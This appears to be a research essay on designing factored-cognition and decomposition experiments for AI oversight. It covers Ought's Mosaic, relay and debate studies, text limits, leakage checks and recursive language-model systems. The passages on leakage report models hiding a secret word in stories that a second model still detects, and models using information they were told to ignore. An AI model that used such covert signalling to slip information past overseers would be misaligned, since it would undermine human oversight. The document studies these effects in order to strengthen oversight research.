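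Ought ran seven one-hour sessions in late 2018, mostly on SAT reading questions. They took about 50 hours of participants' time, including discussions of strategy. The participants came from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. All but the last session had time limits, generally 90 seconds per workspace. In the second session, the group worked on five root questions.

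The time limit forced participants to divide the work, since one person needs 5 to 10 minutes for such a question. But it also made them frantic, and Ought thought this might make the problem harder than necessary. A worker with 90 seconds has to understand an unfamiliar question, decide whether to divide it and write sub-questions that a stranger can follow. If she writes a careless sub-question in the last ten seconds, the tree may fail because she types slowly. Ought became more optimistic about limiting text, for example to 400 characters in and out of each workspace, and giving people longer to think.

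A 400-character text limit is less stressful than a 90-second time limit, but it restricts information more. Someone who reads 240 words a minute can read 360 words in 90 seconds, which is at least half of a typical SAT passage, while 400 characters hold only about 70 words. The text limit also gives fast and slow readers the same amount of information.

The size of a text limit largely determines the shape of the tree. Let R be the number of characters a worker may read, q the length of her question, and t the length of a sub-question together with its answer. The number of sub-questions she can use is then at most

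**s = (R − q) / t, rounded down**

If q = 80, t = 120 and R = 400, a worker can combine two sub-answers, and a worker at the bottom of the tree can read 320 characters of source text. A question that depends on every part of a 5,000-character review then needs 16 workers at the bottom, four levels of decomposition and 31 nodes. With the 650 characters that Ought allowed in 2019, a worker can combine four sub-answers and nine workers can cover the review, so two levels and 13 nodes are enough. A calculation like this shows whether the planned depth could be enough.

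Text limits weaken Ought's original reason for short visits, because a worker who thinks about 400 characters for an hour may reach her conclusion by steps she never writes down. The record contains all the information she received about the problem, but not her reasoning. A sensible compromise is a strict text limit with a time limit that few workers reach.

Even 400 characters, or about 70 words, may be too many for some proposals. In the strictest version of Christiano's scheme, workers see only inputs from a set small enough to check for anything that could mislead or corrupt them. He guessed that a set of 10⁸ inputs would be safe and one of 10³⁰ would not. In ordinary English, that range corresponds to messages of roughly 10 to 38 words. A tree that succeeds with 70 words per worker therefore supports looser versions of factored cognition but does not test the strictest one.

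In early internal experiments, Ought asked participants to hold back, for instance by not using all their time or not opening too many pointers. It then switched to a "no holds barred" rule, under which participants could do anything that Mosaic allowed. Ought said it did this to make taking part simpler, but the change also makes the results easier to interpret. Under the earlier rule, participants who wanted the group to succeed had a motive to open one more pointer, and each had a different idea of how many was too many, so the experimenter didn't know how bounded the workers were. When the software sets the only limits, she knows what they are, and if participants find a loophole, she can see it in the log and close it before the next session.

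Even with the rule, participants had to coordinate. They disagreed, for example, about whether to use up a subtree's remaining time or return it when they could not use it well. Ought collected proposed norms in a shared document, but participants did not follow them consistently.

### Equal limits at every depth

Ought's 2020 study of claims about film reviews shows how unequal limits can spoil a comparison. In a depth-1 tree, a judge decided whether quotes from the review supported the root claim, and could read 200 characters of supporting quotes and 200 of rebuttal quotes. In a depth-2 tree, the judge of the root claim saw subclaims instead of quotes, and could read up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals, which is 50% more text in total.

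The study was partly meant to show whether a deeper tree helps. If depth 2 had done much better, either the extra level of decomposition or the extra 200 characters could have been responsible. Ought saw little difference between the depths, with accuracies of 65% and 69% at settings chosen after the fact. The extra characters favoured depth 2, so they cannot explain why it did not do much better, and some of them were template text that carried no information. Ought still recommended that every judge be able to read the same amount at every step and depth.

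It is better to raise the other limits than to cut the subclaims to 200 characters. Cutting them would be the simplest correction, but the trees had about three subclaims on average, which would leave barely 60 characters for each. One of Ought's examples, that the reviewer emphasizes the film's criticism of Chinese Communism, takes 66. With the other limits raised, every judge gets 400 characters of supporting text and 200 of rebuttals, whether she is checking a root claim against quotes, a subclaim against quotes or a root claim against subclaims. Template text should not count towards the limit. Since judges may not use their full allowance, the experimenter should also record how many characters each one saw.

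Even when every judge has the same limit, the judges in a deeper tree can read more text in total. With three subclaims, the judges of a depth-2 tree can together read up to 2,000 characters of quotes from the review, compared with 600 at depth 1. Providing more evidence is part of the purpose of a deeper tree. To test whether dividing the task helps beyond providing that evidence, the experimenter can add a condition in which one judge reads all the quotes in the tree.

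### Limits for language models

Experimenters now have to limit how much text each language model can read, as they always have with people. If every node in a tree can read the whole document, a correct answer shows only that the model can read the document. GPT-2, which Ought trained to decompose questions in 2019, could take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, about a fifth of a QuALITY story. GPT-5 accepts 272,000 tokens, enough for more than 50 such stories.

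An experimenter who caps the input at 400 characters knows how much text each worker could see and can apply the same cap to next year's model. Counting characters instead of tokens also allows comparisons with human workers, and between models that divide text into tokens differently. Relying instead on the difficulty that models still have with long inputs would make the limit depend on the task, and a newer model may not have that difficulty at all. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) found that GPT-5's performance fell as inputs grew, and fell sooner on more complex tasks. A cap on text does not, however, make a strong model reason like a weak one.

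The program that runs the tree should enforce these caps. If the prompt only tells a model not to read any further, the limit is again self-imposed. The program can measure each input before sending it and give the model only the permitted excerpt, with no access to the source file. It can also start a new conversation for every node and switch off any memory that the provider keeps between conversations.

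A worker's output needs two caps, one on the reply that the parent reads and one on the reasoning before it, which is the model's equivalent of a human worker's thinking time. Ordinary caps on AI agents are far too generous for this purpose. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) gives its test model 50 turns with at most 16,384 output tokens each, or up to 819,200 tokens per attempt, which stops the agent from running forever but barely limits how much work it can do.

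Instructions are also part of a worker's input, and they can affect its results. Zhang and colleagues' recursive version of GPT-5.2 solved 50.6% of LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made up of interdependent parts, and 65.6% when given hints on how to decompose the problems. An experimenter who excludes instructions from the text limit should keep them the same in every condition, because otherwise they may give some workers a good decomposition that others don't get.

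Zhang and colleagues' system is a close modern counterpart of a Mosaic workspace. It stores the user's prompt as a variable in a Python environment and shows the main model only the prompt's length and a short prefix. The variable works like a locked pointer, which the model unlocks by writing code to print excerpts. The system cuts off long printouts. The code can also send excerpts to further model calls, which corresponds to asking sub-questions. When the model stores its result in a variable called Final, the system returns that result as the reply.

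The table gives their scores for GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the sub-calls. "No sub-calls" means the model could inspect the text with code but could not delegate.

| Task | Input length (tokens) | GPT-5, whole prompt | No sub-calls | Depth 1 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine facts from 1,000 documents (BrowseComp-Plus) | 6–11 million | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Classify and count nearly all entries (OOLONG) | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
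| Compare nearly all pairs of entries (OOLONG-Pairs) | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the first task, the prompt did not fit into GPT-5, and access by pointer accounts for almost all the improvement; decomposition added three or four points. Decomposition mattered more on the other two tasks, where a model has to interpret each entry and cannot rely on keyword searches. Without the "no sub-calls" condition, an experimenter could have credited decomposition with all 91 points on the first task. That condition is equivalent to giving a lone bounded worker the same tools as the tree.

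The extra levels did not help every model. With Qwen3-Coder as the main model, the OOLONG score fell from 48 at depth 1 to 32 at depth 3. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to the model's frequent syntax errors, which spread when the sub-calls must also write code.

Zhang and colleagues built their system to handle long prompts, so it does not keep its workers bounded. It shortens each printout but lets the main model print as often as its memory allows. If the cut-off were 2,000 tokens, three printouts would cover an entire QuALITY story. The main model also keeps a history of its code and the shortened printouts, whereas Ought wanted a different worker after each sub-question. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which the running model receives only the text of the current subproblem and returns only the answer to its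 parent.

A decomposition experiment using Zhang and colleagues' system would have to cap the total text each call can print and the length of the excerpts it sends to sub-calls. It would also need a rule for code that searches the whole document, because such code can scan millions of tokens and print a single line. Sub-calls need a budget too. The system's median run on GPT-5 cost less than a direct call, but a few runs in which it had trouble finding an answer raised the average above the cost of a direct call. Zhang and colleagues leave the risk of runaway sub-call costs to future work. Mosaic's rule would limit these costs by giving each call part of its parent's budget and letting it pass on only what it has left.

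## Keeping the rest of the problem out of a worker's view

A correct answer from a tree is evidence for factored cognition only if the workers did not know the rest of the problem. Suppose a worker has to say whether one paragraph of a film review praises the ending. If she knows that the root question asks whether the critic recommends the film, and she has already read three other paragraphs for other nodes, she can form a view of the whole review and answer to match. The tree's answer may well be right, but only because one reader judged the review as a whole.

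Leakage is information about the wider problem or its answer that reaches a node by a route the design was meant to close. It usually makes decomposition look better than it is. It can also hurt results, for example when a worker picks up a wrong idea of the answer at one node and then interprets an ambiguous quote at another node to fit that idea.

### How the information gets in

Human workers can most obviously learn about the rest of the problem by working on several nodes of the same tree. The worker in Ought's formal model never returns, but real participants are too scarce for that. In 2019, Ought ran one tree for more than two months without finishing it. The tree had 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments, which 22 participants shared, or about nine each. By her ninth assignment, a participant could have worked out much of what the judge at the root wanted to know. Even a modest tree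 has this problem, since ten people working through 31 nodes must make at least 21 return visits.

Workers can use general knowledge to fill in what the experiment hides from them. One claim in Ought's 2020 study was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world although China had banned the film. A worker who recognises the film from that description may remember how critics received it and so judge the claim without quotes from the review.

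Memorised test material is a specific case of this problem. Ought took the puzzles for its programming relay from Project Euler, a public website, and people have posted solutions to many of them. A participant who had already seen a puzzle could solve it without the notes left by earlier participants. A language model's training data may include the puzzles and their solutions, as well as the stories and answer key from QuALITY, which has been public since 2021.

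Sub-questions can reveal the root question or a suspected answer. A worker deciding whether a critic recommends a film might ask about each paragraph, "Does this suggest that the critic recommends the film?" Every worker below her then knows the root question. If she instead asks, "What shows that the critic is only pretending to like the ending?", she also reveals which answer she expects.

Writers can give such hints without meaning to. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026), language models were given a secret word, told not to mention it or hint at it, and asked to write a short story. A second model then saw two stories and had to pick the one whose writer had been given a particular word. No story contained the secret word, but the second model was right up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Stronger instructions to avoid the subject mostly made the models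 steer their stories away from it. For example, a model hiding "patience" wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and drives too fast. The second model then chose the wrong story more often than chance, so the stories still carried information about the word.

Jokes of about 12 words did not leak the secret, partly because several models told the same stock joke whatever the secret was. This is not very reassuring for decomposition experiments, because a sub-question has to be about the problem, even if it is as short as a joke.

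Workers can also learn about the rest of the problem from shared notes and stored answers. In Ought's (2018) Mosaic sessions, participants met in a chat during the experiment and built up a shared document of strategies over several sessions. Advice such as "ask for definitions first" is training, but a remark that the letter in the third passage came from the character's sister gives away part of the answer. A software cache, which stores an answer and returns it when the same question comes up again, can also give away answers. If one tree has established who sent the letter, a second tree on the same passage can get the answer without doing any work, perhaps from a worker who had looser limits. An experimenter can allow a cache within a tree but should clear it between conditions.

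Designers can also build the answer into the structure of the tree. An experimenter who has read a detective story with ten suspects and knows that the gardener did it might give her workers the sub-questions "Where was the gardener at nine?" and "Whose boots left the prints?" None of the workers knows the culprit, but by asking the first sub-question she has already narrowed the ten suspects to one.

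Ought's 2020 experts knew as much as an experimenter would, since they had read the whole review before they chose the subclaims and quotes. But they built trees for false claims too (25 of the 49 in the analysis), so a judge couldn't infer that a claim was true just because someone had assembled evidence for it. That protection suits factored evaluation, which tests whether judges can recognise a bad argument. It doesn't help if the experiment is meant to show that workers can find a decomposition themselves, because then the people who write the sub-questions must not know the answer.

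### A text limit does not stop leakage

Text limits keep a worker from reading the whole document, but a short message can still contain the answer. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. English text carries about one bit per character, so a 400-character message can carry about 400 bits. The answer to a multiple-choice question with four options takes at most two bits, so 400 characters can hold about 200 such answers, and 40 characters can hold about 20.

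The estimate of one bit per character goes back to Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). Shannon had a person guess a text letter by letter and counted the guesses each letter took. The easier a letter is to guess, the less information it adds. When the person could see the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. From such counts, Shannon calculated that each character in an alphabet of 26 letters and a space carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. A 400-character message therefore carries roughly 240 to 520 bits, or slightly more because the first few letters are harder to guess.

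Researchers can now check this figure with language models, which assign a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used four models to calculate how many bits it takes to encode the next character of real web pages. With 100 characters of context, the results fell within Shannon's range. They kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters of context, but this makes little difference to a 400-character message. One bit per character is therefore a fair round number for ordinary English. If workers may send any string, the capacity is much higher, since a keyboard with 93 symbols allows 6.5 bits per character, or about 2,600 bits in 400 characters.

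By the same estimate, a 5,000-character review contains about 5,000 bits, so a 400-character limit withholds more than nine-tenths of the text. The limit can't withhold the answer in the same way, because a worker can convey one bit just by choosing between "Is the praise sincere?" and "Is the praise ironic?"

She can only convey what she knows, however. Let A be the answer to the root question, S everything the sender knows, and M her message. Information theory guarantees that

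**I(A; M) ≤ I(A; S)**

where I measures how many bits one thing reveals about another. A worker who has seen nothing but her own node cannot pass on an answer that her node and her general knowledge don't contain. The most dangerous senders are therefore the ones who know more than their node gives them: returning workers, oracles, experts, designers, and models that have memorised the text. Those are the people and programs to keep away from the writing of sub-questions, or at least to watch.

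### Checks and what each can detect

| Check | What the experimenter does | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind baseline | Shows workers the question without any evidence | General knowledge, guessable questions | Leaks between nodes |
| Removing the source text | Replays a finished tree with blank passages | Revealing sub-questions, memorised answers | Memories that only the text would trigger |
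| Changing names or facts | Runs the tree on an altered copy | Answers from memory | Hints from someone who has read the altered copy |
| Changing the root question | Keeps a sub-question fixed under two different roots | Chat, memory of other nodes, software faults | Hints in the sub-question's own wording |
| Contamination reports | Asks workers what they already know and excludes some answers | Overlaps that workers notice | Influence they don't notice |

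Ought used the first and last of these in 2020. Workers in its blind baseline gave a median credence of 50%, which could have hidden weak hunches, because someone who leans slightly towards "true" may still type 50. Making workers choose between true and false reveals such hunches. They chose correctly 20 times out of 51 (39%). If workers were only guessing, a result at least this far from half would occur about one time in six. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 53%, so general knowledge could have given workers an advantage of a few percentage points at most.

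That baseline covers only the root claims. A subclaim can be easy to guess even when its root claim is impossible to guess, so the same test is worth running on a sample of subclaims.

Ought called the problem of returning workers "information contamination" and had three rules for dealing with it. First, it avoided assigning people to the same tree twice when it could, but it also wanted to offer participants steady work, and many of them judged several steps of the same tree. Second, it asked participants whether they were contaminated and excluded their judgments if they said yes. Third, each participant saw either the depth-1 or the depth-2 version of a tree, never both.

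This contamination could affect only the depth-2 trees, which had 4.2 steps on average. A depth-1 tree had a single step, so nobody could judge two steps of it. If seeing several steps helps a judge, contamination favours the deeper trees and could be mistaken for a benefit of depth. It can't have had much effect here, since Ought found little difference between the depths, but a study that does find a difference will need to rule out contamination as the cause.

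Self-reports also require a worker to notice that two quotes come from the same review, and to know how she would have judged the second without seeing the first. The assignment log is more reliable because it records which visits were return visits. The experimenter can compare their accuracy with that of first visits to similar nodes and, if returning workers do better, recompute the tree's score from first visits alone.

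To test whether the sub-questions give away the answers, an experimenter can remove the source text. The experimenter takes a finished tree, keeps every sub-question as written, replaces the passages with blanks and gives the nodes to new workers. If accuracy on the root questions is still above chance, either the sub-questions give away the answers or the workers remember them. Also running a blind baseline, in which workers see only the root question, helps distinguish these explanations. If the baseline accuracy is at chance, the sub-questions are the more likely source.

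Altered documents test whether workers use the text in front of them. Suppose that in the original story a man returns a letter from his sister, and in the altered copy it comes from his employer. A tree that reads the altered copy and blames the sister has drawn on somebody's memory. Xiao Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, uses pairs of this kind, with one fact changed, and a simple score:

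**net use = share of replies that name their own version's fact − share that name the other version's fact**

Guesses cancel out, because always guessing "his sister" gains as much on one copy as it loses on the other. Net use should be near 100% for a tree with access to the letter and near zero for a worker who should know nothing about it. A higher figure for that worker measures the leak.

Changing only the names tests whether workers recognise the document. Search and replace makes this easy, but the new names are not neutral. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) invented twins for many obscure products and organisations, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk. Even with no instructions about whom to imitate, models rated the twins of items with a good record 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale than the twins of items with a bad one. The sound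 of a name can evidently suggest something about the thing it refers to. Using several replacement names for each original makes it less likely that one of them distorts the result.

To test for leaks from elsewhere in the tree, the experimenter can put the same sub-question under two root questions. For example, workers might have to say whether a paragraph describes a captain as tired. One tree's root question is whether he caused a shipwreck, and the other's is whether his crew liked him. The text at the node is identical, so the answers should differ only by chance. If workers in the shipwreck tree say "tired" much more often, they know something about the root question that isn't in the node. With language models, this mainly tests the software, since it can reveal a provider's memory feature that someone forgot to turn off.

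The swap can't detect hints in the sub-question's wording, because the wording stays the same, but Holtzman and West's guessing game can. New workers see a sub-question and two possible answers to the root question, and bet on which one is correct. If they win 65 times out of 100, the wording hints at the answer. The parent may have worked out the answer from evidence she was allowed to see, but if she had no such evidence, the hint is leakage.

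### Isolating language models

A language model can handle every node of a tree without access to its work on the other nodes, as long as each node gets a new conversation. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built an early system of this kind in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. The system first asks a model to split a question into sub-questions, some of which may refer to the answers to others. It sends each sub-question that can stand alone to a separate context, which contains general instructions and worked examples but not the original question. The first model then receives the answers, inserts them into the remaining sub-questions and repeats the process until it has what it needs. A final call receives the original question and all the sub-questions and answers. For example, if the question is whether the band The Shins formed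 before the band Paramore, the system asks in one context when The Shins formed and in another when Paramore formed.

Only the calls that answer sub-questions are isolated. The calls that split the question and combine the answers see it in full, including anything that might mislead them. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues added a user's remark suggesting a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 9.2 points with isolated sub-questions, compared with 21.3 points when the model reasoned step by step in a single context. The model also often wrote one sub-question for each answer option, which passed the options to workers who were not supposed to see the original question. The researchers had edited the worked examples by hand to fix faults such as sub-questions that made no sense alone. Those examples came from the tasks' training questions, so the edits did not reveal the test answers.

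Separate contexts don't remove what a model learned in training, and they require some programming. It would be easier to give the model the whole problem and tell it which parts to ignore. Three studies from 2026 tested whether this works.

In Zhang's experiment, the prompt contained information that the model was not supposed to use. Models were told they were playing a game character who was present while others talked about a hidden object, either in a language the character didn't know or out of earshot. A companion then asked the character about the conversation. Eleven open-weight models used the forbidden information anyway, with a net use of 67% for the unknown language and 72% for speech out of earshot. When asked directly, most of them correctly said what the character could perceive, so asking a model whether it understands the rule is a poor way to check whether it will follow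 the rule.

Proprietary models did much better. Five of the six that Zhang tested stayed at or below 9%, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The exception, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reached 26% when the prompt merely listed the languages the character spoke, but only 3% with more reasoning effort. However, changing the prompt's layout, character description and question raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 0% to 21%, so an experimenter who edits a prompt after checking it can't assume that the result still holds.

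To test the influence of knowledge from training, Lee and colleagues told models to answer as a person who had never heard of a certain product. In 96 questions to each of two models, the simulated person always denied knowing the product. Yet across five models from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families, real products with a good record scored 0.32 points higher on the seven-point scale than their invented twins. Some of that difference may come from the names, since the matching was imperfect. But a denial does not show that a model's answers are free of knowledge from training, so experimenters should not accept one as evidence that there is no contamination.

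Telling a model to ignore what it knows can leave much of that knowledge's effect on accuracy in place. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, asked nine models to forecast events as if it were the start of 2023. Some of the events had happened before the models' training data ended, and others after. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in accuracy between the two groups of events. The later events might have been harder to predict, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions about late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had an average squared error of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data did not, had 0.204, although the two were about equally good at forecasting events that neither could have seen. Researchers can look for memorised test material in the same way, by comparing a model that could have seen the test with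 one that could not, both on the test and on new questions.

Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed the problem. Models trained to reason at length had a larger gap than the other models, but almost 99% of their written reasoning did not refer to later events.

If the prompt contains information the worker shouldn't see, an experimenter can remove it. When Zhang's program removed whatever the character couldn't perceive, net use in the open-weight models fell from 61% to zero. To keep a worker from relying on knowledge from training, an experimenter can use documents written after the model's training ended, or alter existing ones. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes the more radical option of training a model from scratch on text in which placeholders replace the names of people, places and events. Each question and its source text get the same replacements, and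 a program restores the names afterwards. Such a model could not recognise a famous film from its title, though it might still recognise the plot.

### Context that workers are allowed to have

Strict isolation can make a test harder than the system it is meant to represent. A real supervisor would be unlikely to keep an assistant from knowing what a task is for. In the frog example, the worker who measured the width would have left out the legs if she had known that her figure would be used to estimate volume. Ought's judges also lacked context when they assessed the claim that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", which fits teenagers. The critic meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence for this was scattered across the review. If a tree fails because a worker lacked one sentence of background,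 a defender of factored cognition can fairly say that any sensible system would have supplied it.

The experimenter can answer this objection by deciding in advance what background every worker may have, such as the root question or a description of the document. The software attaches this background to each node, and it counts towards the text limit. If workers can add background as they see fit, some will pass on a sentence and others a summary of everything they know, and the experimenter won't be able to say how isolated the workers were.

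If context counts toward a worker's character limit, it leaves less room for sub-answers and source text. In the earlier calculation, a worker with a limit of 400 characters could combine two sub-answers. With 100 characters of context, she has room for only one, so the tree can no longer combine separate pieces. With 60 characters of context, she can still combine two, but a worker at the bottom reads 260 characters of the source instead of 320. A 5,000-character review then needs 20 workers at the bottom instead of 16, and 39 nodes in total instead of 31.

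Where possible, a program rather than a model should select the worker's context. When Zhang asked models to filter a scene down to what a character could perceive, they often removed permitted information too. In two of the four kinds of scene, the characters' use of permitted facts fell by 29 and 41 points, compared with less than 4 points when a program did the filtering. The program also kept harmless traces of a hidden event, such as the fact that someone had put something away. Characters mentioned the part they could have seen in 100% of replies when the program kept it, but in 32% when Zhang deleted the whole event.

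Running the same trees with and without the declared context shows how much that context affects accuracy. If accuracy hardly changes, the results are consistent with the stricter claim that workers can solve the problem without it. If the tree succeeds only when every worker knows the root question, the experiment supports a weaker claim, that people can solve a problem in pieces when they all know what the pieces are for. That may be enough for many oversight schemes, but not for those that rely on workers being unable to tell what they are working on.

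## Recruiting and training human workers

The worker H in Ought's formal set-up performs the same way every time. Real participants differ in ability, improve with practice and may get help from outside the experiment. Any of these can change a tree's score more than dividing the task does. Ought's 2018 programming relay controlled for none of them, which makes its results hard to interpret.

### The relay experiment

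Buck Shlegeris, a programmer, proposed the relay in 2017 as a game for trying out Christiano's ideas about amplification. An organiser emails a hard programming problem to the first player, who has ten minutes to reply with the email that the second player will receive. The game continues with new players until someone solves the problem. Shlegeris suggested a puzzle about cube numbers from Project Euler. He didn't expect to get far with it in ten minutes, but was 75% confident that he could solve it in five hours.

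Shlegeris imagined that players would keep a list of tasks at the top of the email. The first player might think of three approaches and ask for a short investigation of each. Later players would write the three summaries, and another would read them and pursue the most promising approach. He wanted to know how much splitting the work into ten-minute pieces slows it down, and how the slowdown depends on the length of the pieces. He thought ten-second pieces would be impossible and two-week pieces much easier.

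Ben Goldhaber ran the game for Ought from September to November 2018. Players shared a document for notes and an online code editor, and a relay ended when someone found an answer that the Project Euler website confirmed. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. In total, 103 programmers volunteered, worked for about 48 hours and solved four of the 40 problems they started. In its December 2018 update, Ought gave slightly different counts: 98 people had signed up and made 281 attempts, which took about 47 hours.

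Players solved one problem, Prize Strings, in three turns. On another, A Scoop of Blancmange, 13 attempts led to an answer that was wrong by only 0.00000001, which still counted as a failure. The longest chain had 41 players, who had to count the numbers below a certain limit that contain all ten digits and in which neighbouring digits always differ by one. Their program recorded which digits each number had used, but one line marked the first digit as unused. The bug was still there when the last player finished, after almost seven hours of work, and it probably contributed to the failure. Ten minutes was too short for a player to understand the whole program and find the mistake.

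Reading could also take up a whole turn. One player sometimes opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and had no time left to add anything. The same player made the most progress when the notes described a specific task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which anyone could do without understanding the full problem.

### Why the result is hard to interpret

Most problems got too little work. Players made 281 attempts on 40 problems, an average of about seven attempts, or 70 minutes, per problem. One person working alone might have needed that long, and Ought expected a relay to be substantially slower. Players made fewer than five attempts on 15 of the problems.

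Most players also had little practice. The 98 people in Ought's count made fewer than three attempts each on average, and since a minority did much of the work, the typical volunteer made even fewer. Ought found that people usually needed several attempts to get a feel for the game. At first they tried to solve as much of the problem as they could, but the group would have done better if they had made a small contribution and left the next player in a better position.

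Players' skill also varied widely, which makes the successes as hard to interpret as the failures. A chain that succeeds in three turns may have had one excellent programmer who did nearly all the work. In a long chain, a few careless players can do lasting damage. If each of 41 players has a 3% chance of introducing a bug that nobody later finds, the chance that the final program contains at least one such bug is 71%.

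Ought had no solo results on the same problems to compare with the four successes. The relay also limited only the players' time. Every player could read the original problem and all the notes, so even a high success rate would not have shown that people can work on pieces of a problem without seeing the whole problem.

### A design that separates the causes

A better relay experiment would begin with a pre-test in which each candidate works alone on several puzzles, with as much time as a relay would get. The experimenter then drops puzzles that people can solve in ten minutes and recruits players who can solve most of the others. The main experiment uses new puzzles of the same difficulty, since scores used for selection can't be reused as results.

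Suppose she recruits 40 players and divides them into two groups of 20 with similar pre-test scores. The groups stay together for four blocks of six puzzles. In each block, the first group does three puzzles by relay, and two of its members attempt each of the other three alone. The second group swaps the two sets of puzzles, so every puzzle appears in both conditions and nobody sees the same puzzle twice. For each solo puzzle, one of the two members works before the block's relays and the other after them. A relay lasts up to 20 turns, one per group member, for a total of 200 minutes, and a solo player also gets 200 minutes.

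| Possible cause of failure | What the results would look like |
|---|---|
| Puzzles too hard for these players | Solo players fail too |
| Chains too short | Relays are still producing new solutions near the 20th turn |
| Too little practice at relays | Relays improve between blocks by more than solo players do |
| Dividing the work | Solo players succeed, but practised groups fail even in long relays |

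The 24 relays would take up to 240 hours, plus the pre-test, compared with about 100 hours for Ought's relay and Mosaic experiments together. They would give a success rate with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect only a large difference. Six relays per block are far too few to measure improvement by counting solved puzzles, so the experimenter should also record partial progress, such as how many parts of the program pass their tests.

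*Break It Down* (Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, 2015) used a similar design to compare large tasks with small ones. After a practice round, 110 paid participants each did one type of task both whole and in pieces, in random order. Some added up ten prices on a receipt, both all at once and by adding one price at a time to a running total. Others sorted seven lines of numbers or transcribed 30 seconds of speech. Participants made fewer errors with the small pieces in all three tasks, though the receipts and the sorting took longer in pieces. On average, 77% preferred the small pieces.

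These participants did all the pieces themselves, and the software decided how to divide the work. The result shows that small steps can reduce errors even when the same person does all of them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that writing down intermediate results relieves people of some of the mental work. The result doesn't show that people can solve a problem without seeing the whole, or that they can find a good way to divide it.

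Comparing a tree of isolated workers with one person who does the task undivided mixes the benefit of small steps with the harm from isolation. To separate them, the experimenter can add a condition in which one person does every node of the tree in turn. If that person gets 80% of the root questions right, compared with 70% for the person doing the undivided task and 65% for the isolated workers, small steps raised accuracy by 10 points and isolation lowered it by 15. In July 2018, Ought planned to compare isolated workers with one person doing a whole tree, using about five participants (Ought, 2018).

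The order of tasks also affects how fast people work. Cai, Iqbal and Teevan found in *Chain Reactions* (2016) that people completed simple writing tasks faster when they had just done another of the same type. If workers in one condition do ten similar nodes in a row and those in another switch between types, some of the difference in speed will come from the order.

### Learning to work as a group

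Relay players can't easily trust code written by strangers. Partly for this reason, Ought moved to stable teams. It also wanted a mostly persistent group for its Mosaic sessions, so that participants could build up expertise. A group that stays together can agree on how to mark finished work, how much to explain and when to stop. Some relay players worked out such norms themselves. They labelled their notes so others could see what to skip, wrote tests for parts of the program, and kept lists that separated tasks ready for the next player from those still too vague.

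By 2019, Ought had turned its experiments into a game in which a judge with a limited view of a text questioned two experts, one honest and one malicious. Ought expected participants to learn which questions worked as they tried to win, and hoped that better strategies would emerge this way. Over 60 people worked on these experiments, for a total of more than 150 hours a week.

Play produced some interesting tactics, but Ought concluded in *What we do and why* that it was not the most effective way to develop strategies. Ought wanted strategies that would also work on open-ended questions, and many of those that participants tried depended on the rules of the game or on the texts being Pitchfork music reviews. Ought's own employees also found general strategies hard to invent, and it decided that a few people, preferably with a background in probability and logic, needed to spend concentrated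 time on the problem. The participants had averaged about two and a half hours a week each, although Ought's advertisement had said they would probably want to spend 5 to 20.

The strategies Ought considered promising were fairly general. In one, the judge splits each expert's answer into separate claims and asks for evidence for each. In another, the experts have to state how likely each answer is to be right and which parts of it might be misleading. In a third, from Christiano and the researcher William Saunders, the judge always asks which procedure to use to choose between the two answers, and then follows it. Ought thought none of these was sufficient on its own.

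Ought then had its employees design the strategies and planned to test how well participants carried them out, starting with single-level trees. This makes the experiment easier to run and failures easier to trace, but a success would show that bounded workers can follow a good decomposition, not that they can find one.

An experimenter can check whether a strategy works for only one game by testing it on another. For example, a group could practise on music reviews until its scores stop rising, then use the same strategy on short stories with a different limit on questions. A second group would do the short stories without any practice. If the practised group does no better than the second group, it has mostly learned about music reviews. The experimenter should choose the second game in advance and keep it from whoever designs the strategy.

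### Experienced participants in a debate study

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) at New York University made training part of the design of their study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They recruited 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, all with at least a year of competitive experience. The other seven participants were six members of the research team and a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. All 19 served as both debaters and judges. The debaters could read a story from QuALITY and argued for different answers to a question about it, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from the story.

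Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates. Accuracy was 74% in a comparison condition called consultancy, where the judge talked to a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. After every session, participants saw the correct answer and filled in a feedback form. They met regularly to go over cases that had gone wrong. Judges learned, for instance, to ask a consultant to extend particular quotations, because the surrounding text might contradict the consultant's claims.

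Even in this group, judges differed in skill about as much as the two methods differed in results. The two best judges were right in all 36 of their debates. Some of that must be luck, but the statistical model that Michael and colleagues fitted to the results allows for this, and its variance estimate implies that about two-thirds of judges would be right between 79% and 90% of the time in the long run. A study that gave most of its debates to the better judges could therefore find a difference of several percentage points between the methods even if debate didn't help.

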